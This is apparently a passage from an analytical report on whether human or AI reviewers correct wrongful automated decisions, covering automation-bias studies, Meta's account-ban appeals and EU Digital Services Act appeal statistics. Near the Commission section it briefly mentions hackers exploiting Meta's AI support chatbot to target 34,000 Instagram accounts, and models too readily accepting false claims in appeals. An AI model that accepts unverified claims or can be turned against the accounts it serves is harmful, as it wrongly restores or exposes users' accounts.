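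Unaided students in the experiment rejected most of the seriously defective cases. They had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Unaided officials also did well in the Colorado trial, where quality reviewers preferred their questions to those the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The officials may have been unusually skilled, but they also had no backlog and knew that researchers were studying their work. Such results may be too optimistic for an office with a backlog like Nevada's.

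Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work than approving it. Suppose a caseworker has 40 appeals and four hours. Approving a draft takes two minutes, while overriding one takes twenty because the caseworker must write reasons and get a manager's consent. To finish all 40 appeals in time, the caseworker can override at most eight drafts. If 16 of the first decisions were wrong and the model drafted rulings upholding all 16, the catch rate could not exceed 50%, however good the caseworker's judgment was.

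Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right.

### Designs that help people disagree

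The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They were also shown assessments that were presented as an AI system's but written by the researchers. These were right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw each assessment before giving their own judgment and half saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when people saw them before judging.

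Agudo and colleagues describe earlier studies with similar results. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and they were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer. In another, about the carbohydrate content of meals, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to accept it when it was wrong, though some still did.

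An agency that wanted an independent first judgment would have to hide the original decision as well as the draft, even when a person made that decision. *Man and machine* cites research suggesting that judges setting bail rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, though they claim to weigh many factors. The reviewer would then have to work through the whole case, losing much of the time a draft saves. An agency could limit this extra work by requiring a blind first judgment only in a random sample of appeals, or in those where the person appealing submits new documents.

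Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. Green considers this worth testing but does not treat it as a proven safeguard. If only overrides need reasons, upholding a decision is easier than overriding it. A more balanced rule would require reasons for both, so the caseworker would have to explain why Ms Hale's payslips did not change the result.

Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Experience with a bad system may not be enough either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked. Feedback on individual answers seems more promising. *Man and machine* notes that people predicted reoffending better in a study that gave them immediate feedback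 on whether they were right than in studies that did not.

Real appeals rarely have a known right answer, so the feedback could come from seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers that the agency places among real appeals. Some seeded cases could include a wrong draft, to give caseworkers practice at rejecting wrong drafts and to measure how often they do. More general advice to be sceptical could make caseworkers less accurate when the draft is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people checking chatbot answers, those who trusted chatbots more did worse when the answer was wrong but better when it was right.

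### What people want from an appeal

Offering an appeal does not necessarily make people feel better treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on different ways of appealing against content moderation decisions. None of the appeal designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, people challenged the decision but also the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who only checks whether a post broke the rules cannot answer those wider complaints.

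Sometimes the rule itself is the problem. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it had a "real name" policy. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong. Reviewing the same profile again, even accurately, would not help someone whose genuine name looks false to the system, but a chance to explain would.

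Other experiments have found that appeals do improve perceptions. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) studied reactions to automated decisions about loans and illegal holiday rentals. In a crowdsourced experiment, explanations and a way to appeal made people rate the information and the procedure as fairer, but human oversight had no clear effect. This result differs from that of the Facebook experiment, perhaps because people expect different things from a lender or a city than from a social media company. The studies also used different measures, so they do not settle whether appeals improve perceptions.

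In a later study by Yurrita Semperena, human intervention did increase perceived fairness. People's reactions also depended on who made the decision, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. People appeared to care whether the decision-maker was competent, well-meaning and honest. A letter that says only "a human reviewed your case" gives an appellant little information about these qualities.

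Research on content moderation is similarly divided. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, cites work by Lyons and others in which users considered human moderation fairer and less biased than algorithmic moderation, but also a study in which users considered algorithms less biased and more transparent. Whether people prefer a human may depend on which human and which algorithm they have in mind.

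Yurrita Semperena's interviews about holiday rentals suggest that people's ability to contest a decision also depends partly on their dealings with officials and third parties. Ms Hale, for example, may need the payroll clerk to confirm the dating mistake and a caseworker to tell her which document would prove it. An online form lets her appeal at any hour, but it may not give her anyone to ask for help.

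### Perceived fairness and accuracy

People can feel more fairly treated even when the reviewer catches no more errors. Suppose an agency replaces its one-line rejections with clear, polite letters, but its reviewer still relies on the payroll total. Ms Hale may feel that someone listened to her, but she will still lose her benefit. Yurrita Semperena's experiments measured how people perceived a process, so they cannot show whether explanations or human intervention made decisions more accurate.

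Staff can be mistaken about quality too. All eight officials in the Colorado trial rated the AI tool as useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and did not measurably improve the questions. A survey showing that caseworkers are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that a sign-off system works.

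Accuracy can also improve without affecting how people feel about the process. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of the people being sued respond. If an AI assistant helps the court reject more defective claims, some of those who don't respond will escape a debt they did not owe. They will have had no hearing, and they may never learn that anyone checked the claim.

Perceived fairness can still affect how many errors an agency corrects, because people who expect nothing from an appeal may not make one. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, 2,000 wrongly treated people appealed, and Reviewer A corrected 1,800 of the errors. Suppose the agency replaced A with a perfect AI reviewer, but people distrusted it so much that only 1,000 of the 2,000 appealed. The agency would then correct 1,000 errors, 800 fewer than with A. How many people would stay away is unknown, because these experiments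 measured what participants thought of a process, not whether they would use it when their own money was at stake.

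## Online platforms: how appeals against automated removals and bans are handled

Social media companies come closest to using AI both to make decisions and to review appeals against them. Their automated systems remove posts and disable accounts, often before a person has looked at them, and AI models now handle some requests for review, though outsiders can't easily tell how many. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or are tested (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Most of the evidence below concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

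### From a ban to an appeal

YouTube creators appeal through YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing a channel, and TikTok users appeal from the notice in the app. Meta has added an AI support assistant, which it announced in March (Meta, 2026). On Facebook, this chatbot can help users understand why a post was removed, what their appeal options are and what happens next.

Meta disables accounts in two ways, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. After most violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts that collect too many. It can also disable an account after one very severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

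A review of a strike-based ban could easily be just a recount of the strikes, which would confirm the total even if Meta had issued half of them by mistake. A fresh review has to re-examine the posts behind the strikes and consider any explanation the user offers.

| Stage at Meta | What Meta, regulators or users have reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Too many strikes, or one severe violation | Whether a person or a system made a particular ban |
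| Notice | Meta says it gives the reasons EU law requires, but some users say they got no specific reason | Which posts or behaviour led to a particular ban |
| Appeal | EU users could not explain their appeal or attach evidence, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings | Who or what will read the evidence once users can attach it |
| Ruling | People play "a key role" in appeals against account bans | How many appeals a person decides, and whether one model makes both decisions |
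| After a refusal | Meta told at least one user that she could not ask for another review | How often Meta reopens a case it has closed |

### The dispute over YouTube's appeals

In autumn 2025, YouTube removed several tutorials about bypassing Windows 11's installation requirements as harmful or dangerous. The creators appealed and lost so quickly that they doubted a person had watched the videos. YouTube later restored the videos. It told the technology site Ars Technica that neither the removals nor the appeal decisions resulted from an automation issue.

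YouTube's answer rules out a malfunction more clearly than it rules out automation, because a system that worked as configured but applied the rule too broadly would not have had an "issue" in this sense. The speed of the rejections doesn't show whether they were automated, since an employee can approve a recommendation in seconds. If people did make both decisions, the episode is an example of human reviewers making the same error. Even if the creators had known that a person rejected their appeals, they would not have known whether that person had watched the tutorials.

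### What "a key role" could mean

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would continue to play "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It did not give appeals over single posts as an example, although such posts can lead to strikes and eventually a ban.

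Four months later, the New York Times described a process with far less human involvement. According to Constantin's summary of the report, Meta said in March that it would give AI more power both to judge accounts and to handle appeals, then laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

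Meta's promise and the Times report could both be accurate. A company could say that people play a key role whether employees decide every account appeal from the evidence, approve a model's drafts, or write the model's instructions and check a small sample of its rulings. A banned user would get a fresh human review only in the first case.

The available figures don't show which of these Meta does, because they don't separate appeals from first decisions. Wallace cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of "review requests" by June, and that Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some violation categories by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same 50% for content review, citing Axios. The plan in its title is broader than the reported goal of 90% automation in some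 categories.

In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an article for the news site netzpolitik.org, the German journalist Ströbele Romero (2026) reports asking Meta whether it guarantees human oversight when it reviews an appeal, and how an appeal can work if it is judged by the same system that imposed the ban. Meta did not answer these questions. The answers could matter legally, because the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

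Language coverage is one good reason to use AI in these reviews. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its previous coverage was about 80 languages. If no available reviewer reads the language of a user's post, the user may get a better review from a model that can process it. Meta also says it will deploy the systems only after they have consistently outperformed its current methods, which is a sensible test if it includes performance on appeals.

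### What Meta's accuracy figures leave out

According to Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts, cited by Constantin, the company's new AI tools find 10% more violations than human reviewers do, with 13% fewer mistakes. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had raised.

The first two figures depend on what counts as a mistake. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules, and "mistakes" means both missed violations and wrongful removals. The invented numbers below fit both of Meta's percentages.

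| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,000 | 1,410 |
| All mistakes | 3,000 | 2,610 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and catches 10% more violations, but it wrongly removes 41% more posts. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, then wrongful removals fall from 1,000 to 870 and users are better off. Which errors Meta counts matters for appeals because catching more violations doesn't help a user who lost a post or an account.

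An average across categories can also hide large differences. Meta says that in one early test, AI caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If some categories improve that much, others could get worse while the overall number of mistakes still falls by 13%.

Even if wrongful removals really fall, more of them could go uncorrected if an AI reviewer catches a smaller share on appeal. Suppose every affected user appeals. If human reviewers catch half of 1,000 wrongful removals, 500 posts stay down. If an AI reviewer catches only 20% of 870 wrongful removals made by a similar AI, 696 stay down. The AI reviewer would have to catch about 43% to leave only 500 down. Meta's figures compare AI with human staff, but they don't include catch rates on appeal or how often the first system and the reviewer make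 the same mistake.

The answer about older tools also covers only the original bans, not the appeals. If a newer model reviewed the five bans and upheld them, the cases would be evidence against that model as a reviewer, regardless of what imposed the bans. If older software or people handled the appeals, the cases would provide little evidence about the new model. Meta could resolve this by publishing who or what imposed each ban and decided each appeal.

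The figures also depend on who decided which rulings were wrong. If Meta's own staff did, they would miss any wrong ruling where they and the model misapplied the rules in the same way. A sample checked by outsiders who could see the user's evidence would be more informative.

### What banned users report

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated and the ban as wrongful.

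Reviewing the same material a second time may not correct a mistaken ban. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over the accounts. A reviewer who looked only at the posts could correctly find a violation and still punish the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened.

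Some people can't find a working appeal. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had disabled his linked Facebook account. He told Ströbele Romero that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed its link to object, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had submitted none.

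A human contact is of little use in an appeal if that person has no authority to change the decision. Ann Austin, the founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, bought Meta Verified, which promises access to support staff. She reached a person only once, and that person could not help. Meta permanently deactivated the Instagram account after a few months.

In a public comment to the Oversight Board, one user reports that Meta disabled their Facebook account after falsely flagging an old post as child sexual exploitation. Meta restored the post and the account on appeal and confirmed the mistake, but it left the linked Instagram account disabled and offered no way to appeal that. Another commenter lost an Instagram account of more than 15 years over copyright complaints. The rights holder later withdrew the complaints, but the commenter says there was no way to have Meta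 reconsider. A reversal rate would count the Facebook case as a success, and it would omit the copyright case if Meta never opened a second review.

Prominent accounts can get help faster. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but Wallace reports that its administrators were locked out for several hours. In Brazil, where the electoral court had ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, Meta's listed measures included having a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta can therefore arrange quick human review for a few important accounts, but this doesn't show that it could do so for everyone.

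The No Kings case also shows how hard it can be to contest a ban based on behaviour. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude model reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. It said automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. A reviewer would have needed the activity records to find this mistake, because the coalition's posts would not have revealed it. The coalition would have needed to know what Meta thought the account had done.

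These reports can't show how often Meta's reviewers fail. People who lost an appeal have more reason to contact a journalist than people who won, and some may leave out their own violations. Reporters also tend to choose striking cases. But many wrongly banned users never complain publicly. Meta's admission in the No Kings case establishes that the first decision was wrong, but in most of the other cases outsiders have only the user's version of events. They also can't see whether a person or a model read the appeal, since the user can get the same standard letter either way.

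### The Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on whether Meta was right to disable an account permanently. The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because of these threats.

The case was a poor test of Meta's appeals. Meta referred it to the Board without an appeal to the Board from the banned user. Employees had looked at the posts together only because the journalist knew people at Meta and complained to them directly. The Board was therefore reviewing a human decision, which it considered correct, while most commenters were complaining about automated decisions they thought were wrong.

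More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions for submission. Many commenters said they could not appeal or had received no explanation, and others said hackers had used their accounts. Many believed that no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal. Because the commenters chose to write in, their complaints don't show how common each problem is among all banned users. But the number and consistency of the complaints gave the Board a reason to look beyond the single case.

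The Oversight Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and companies should explain bans in detail, including the role of automation in the review. McConnell, a member of the Board, is more specific in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. He wants companies to tell users whether and how they used AI, both in reviewing content or behaviour and in imposing a penalty.

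Disclosure of this kind would let users tell whether an AI had reviewed a human decision or an AI decision. A label such as "AI-assisted" would not be enough, because users would also need to know whether the same model made both decisions and whether a person read the appeal before ruling on it. Even then, disclosure would only help users identify a weak review, and they would still need a way to challenge it.

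The Board also wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases". If a model selects these cases and passes on only those where its confidence is low, human reviewers will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Rodney's case might have been one of these mistakes, because a hacker's posts can clearly break the rules. A better system would also send human reviewers the appeals that contain new information, such as a claim that someone else controlled the account, and a random sample of the rest.

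Prioritising makes sense given the volume. According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons. If it disabled one billion and 0.1% of the owners appealed, having a person spend five minutes on each appeal would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time employees. If 5% appealed, it would take about 2,500 employees. Whether Meta could afford a human review of every account appeal depends heavily on how many it receives and how long a proper review takes.

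The Board's recommendations are not binding, although Meta must respond to them within 60 days. The Board is also not yet authorised to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. In the EU, these users can take their case to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation certified under the Digital Services Act, but its decisions do not bind the platform either.

### The European Commission's case against Meta

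The European Commission has more power than the Oversight Board because it enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. It opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had breached its duty to let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

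The Commission objected that users could not explain why they disagreed with a decision or provide supporting evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had forwarded dozens of complaints. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, Commission officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms and said that people had great difficulty appealing when Meta blocked a Facebook page. Meta denied breaching the law, saying that it had already changed its appeal tools and was confident that they complied.

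Unless the user provides an explanation or evidence, the reviewer may not know that hackers had taken over the account, and may well repeat the first error.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), so the changes are due by the end of March 2027. Meta will add a text box to appeals and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). The other commitments mostly concern reporting illegal content, which will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

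The text box and attachments could greatly help someone like Rodney if she lived in the EU, because she could explain that hackers had taken over her accounts and attach proof of her identity. Three files may be too few to dispute many separate strikes, though the text box might partly make up for that. People outside the EU will benefit only if Meta extends the changes to them.

However, new evidence makes a review more independent only if it can affect the result. The commitments would allow Meta to have an employee read every file. They would also allow it to have a model summarise the files for an employee who might never open them, or to have a model read the files and propose rulings for staff to approve in bulk. In either of the last two cases, the model could be the same one that made the original decision.

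Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), she still wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence at this stage and what part automation will play, and she wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

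The Commission closed its case without answering these questions. It told Ströbele Romero that the closure is not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. It will keep monitoring the company and could open a new case, but it has no open proceedings over Meta's content moderation or complaint routes.

Whoever reads the files will also need a way to check them. A user who posted prohibited material can claim that hackers did it, and in the experiments on false claims in written appeals, some models accepted such statements too easily. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts, so a system that accepts whatever it is told can do serious harm. But rejecting every unverified claim would fail people like Rodney.

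Meta already holds some of the evidence that could settle these cases. In its March announcement, it described an AI system that recognised an account takeover from a login in a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless on its own. A reviewer with the same records could compare them with the dates of the disputed posts. A model that did this could review a hacking claim better than an employee who saw only the posts and the user's three files.

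## Online platforms: what the appeal figures show

Social media platforms in the EU reverse about a third of the decisions that users challenge. When an outside body can see the disputed content, it disagrees with the platform more than half the time. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish many of these figures. The totals below don't separate appeals decided by people from those decided by models, so they are much better evidence of how often users win than of how well AI reviews appeals.

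### Complaints to the platforms themselves

In the DSA's first two years, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms had to report in a standard format. The largest platforms reported 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, and they reversed their decisions in full or in part in 39.1% of these cases, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

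Reversal rates varied widely around the average. Online shops had the highest, with 93.5% at SHEIN and 67.1% at Amazon. The table compares the rates at social media companies with the precision they reported for their automated moderation, collected by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Precision is the share of an automated system's actions that were correct, by the platform's own measure.

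| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints decided | Reversed | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 97.6% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% | 96% and 97% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 94% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 86% |

TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. It reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its rules. If 2.4% of those were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and some people with a good case presumably never complained. Many of the reversals may have concerned other decisions, such as refusals to remove reported posts. TikTok may also define a mistake more narrowly when it measures precision than when it rules on complaints, or its reviewers may reverse many correct decisions.

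YouTube has the opposite problem. By its own measure, about 14% of its automated actions on users' content were wrong, but it reversed fewer than 10% of the decisions users complained about. If users are at least as likely to complain about wrong decisions as about correct ones, at least 14% of complaints concerned wrong decisions, and YouTube's reviewers reversed at most about 70% of those. The 70% limit is rough because the complaints also cover decisions not made by automated systems.

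Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how many it reversed. The overall reversal rate including these complaints could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions made for this reason. Some probably stopped real abuse, but the platform judges which complaints are unfounded. A user whose appeals keep failing because of the same reviewer error could look like someone abusing the system.

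### How reliable the platforms' reports are

Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports of eight social media platforms with the EU's public database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. All eight had problems with their data. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its rules, but the database contained only about 170,000. These mismatches are a reason to treat the complaint figures as approximate, though they don't show that those figures are wrong.

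Labels for automation were also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, even though it acted almost instantly. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission discussed the reports and the database with platforms and national regulators, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

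Even accurate labels on the first decisions would not show who reviewed the appeals. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automated systems made 94.1% of its roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, so most appeals against its removals probably challenge a machine's decision. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Social Media Today also reports that Meta's fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 in its latest report. If the same staff handle complaints, they have less time for each one unless AI does more of the work or users complain less.

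### Disputes before outside bodies

Users can also take a case to one of eleven out-of-court dispute bodies. The largest published set of results in this section comes from Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which checks whether platforms followed their own rules, with reference to human rights. It asks the platform for the disputed content and may rule for the user by default if the content doesn't arrive within 30 days. If the platform left the post up, the centre can sometimes use the user's link instead.

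The table shows Appeals Centre Europe's results from its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The last row combines the reviewed cases and the default decisions.

| Type of decision | Number | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, content reviewed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up, content reviewed | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts, content reviewed | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
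| All cases with content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
| Default decisions | 7,378 | 100% |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. For users who have lost a post or an account, the rates of 52% and 35% are more relevant than the 59% average.

Outside review hardly works for suspended accounts. Users brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 disputes. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. As a result, most of these users won by default without anyone reviewing their ban.

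Even when a platform cooperates, the Appeals Centre asks only for the last post that led to the suspension. If the platform suspended an account over several strikes, that post won't show whether the earlier strikes were mistakes. During this period the Centre also excluded disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped someone like Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted after hackers took them over.

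Internal appeals over platform accounts can also be hard to win. Apple granted 8 of 370 appeals against account terminations, or about 2%, according to *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026). The rate alone doesn't show how many of those terminations were mistakes.

In the year to September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 74% of the cases where it saw the content, up from 59%, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The mix of cases also changed, so the rise does not necessarily mean that moderation got worse. The Centre reviewed more than 1,000 posts reported as scams that platforms had left up, and found that 86% broke the rules, as Irish Legal News reports in *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. Before April 2026 it had ruled on only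 45 such posts. Scams would need to make up about 56% of the reviewed cases to explain the whole rise, assuming the rate for all other cases stayed at 59%.

Content is still missing from many disputes. Over the same year, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

### User Rights and early reversals

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

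Missing information had a large effect here too. User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed in content-restriction cases where it expected the platform to supply the content. Nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. The 72.1% figure is therefore the better guide to how often its reviewers actually disagreed with a platform.

User Rights also shows platforms the user's explanation at the start and invites them to reconsider. Platforms reversed their own decision at this point in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. For some users, a second review that included their explanation may have been enough. But platforms also pay for these proceedings, so some may have reversed to avoid further work, whether or not the first decision was wrong.

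A favourable ruling does not always restore a post or an account. Overall, platforms handled content in line with User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases, but the rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Users got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta.

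The Appeals Centre has similar trouble. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three campaign groups about hateful posts. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that the Centre knew of only a "handful" of cases in which platforms had carried out its decisions on harmful content. The Centre doesn't receive consistent information on compliance, so the true number could be higher.

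### Why 85.5% is not an error rate

Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025 and ruled against the platforms in 6,641 (85.5%), according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. This percentage does not measure how often platforms get contested decisions wrong.

Default decisions can account for most of the excess over 59%. If platforms lose 59% of the disputes in which the outside body sees the content, as at the Appeals Centre, and lose by default in all the others, defaults would have to make up about 65% of decisions to produce an overall rate of 85.5%. At the Appeals Centre, they made up 72%.

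The increase in the overturn rate over time also suggests that defaults raise it. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Commission. Platforms are unlikely to have become that much worse at moderation in six months. The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025, and these soon became its most common type of dispute and usually ended in a default. The two rates may also cover different cases, so defaults may not explain the whole increase.

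Users brought only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the same period. If all 6,641 of the outside bodies' rulings against platforms were correct and concerned rejected complaints, they would show that at least one in about 4,200 rejections was a mistake. The true share could be far higher, but these rulings aren't enough to estimate it.

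How the bodies are funded may affect which cases they receive. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that current fees reward quantity over quality. Users can choose a body and pay nothing, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. A body therefore gains from more disputes, and a reputation for siding with users might help it attract them. The argument also suits platforms, which would pay less if fewer people complained, and the article draws on an industry partnership's work with them.

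Sullivan and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which an outside dispute process made a platform's decisions more accurate. But the rulings were binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The results may not carry over to the DSA, under which rulings are non-binding and weak complaints cost users nothing. A fee might discourage weak complaints but could also deter people with strong cases who have little money.

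### HateAid's test with illegal posts

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested the reporting and appeals process between April 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in *Rights without reach*. Its lawyers selected 301 posts that they considered very likely to be illegal and reported them to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. When platforms left posts up, HateAid filed 134 internal complaints and began 50 proceedings before four outside bodies.

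HateAid chose posts that its lawyers considered illegal. Platforms removed 44% of the posts after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025, while the success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% to 7.2%. If the lawyers were right about every post, the complaint figures show roughly how often complaints corrected decisions to leave illegal content up. They are unusually informative because the correct decision in each case was known, at least in the lawyers' view. However, the sample was not representative, and because it included no lawful posts, it could not be used to measure how often platforms would wrongly remove a lawful post after a complaint.

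Meta decided HateAid's complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share succeeded. In 2024, Facebook took more than seven days to decide half of the complaints, and 37.5% succeeded. In 2025, it decided 94% in under three days, and only 6% succeeded. On Instagram, the success rate fell from 33% to zero. Meta had also loosened its rules on some political and religious content in January 2025. HateAid argues that this should not have affected illegal posts, but the looser rules could explain part of the fall in success without any change in who reviewed the complaints.

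TikTok's response times were the clearest sign of automation. In 2024, 76% of the complaints and 62% of the reports that it decided took exactly 30 minutes each. Other decisions arrived after intervals such as 1 hour 30 minutes. TikTok did not tell HateAid in any case that it had used automation. TikTok says software first checks reports of illegal content against its rules, and a person checks for illegality only if the software finds no violation. The pattern fits automated decisions, but TikTok could also have been sending out human decisions in batches every half hour.

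X decided 88% of complaints in less than an hour and upheld about 20% of them, while TikTok upheld none in 2025. X says people oversee all of its decisions on reports and complaints. Speed alone can't show whether that is true, as in the dispute over YouTube's appeals. Speed is also a poor guide to quality here, since X handled complaints fastest and was also among the platforms most likely to reverse a decision.

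The outside bodies were slower. In 25 of the 50 proceedings, HateAid had no decision after 90 days, the normal legal limit. Of the 25 decisions it received, 20 confirmed that the post was illegal, four found that the platform had already removed it, and one rejected the request. Platforms removed the post after about two-thirds of the rulings. After all stages, 43% of the 301 posts were still online.

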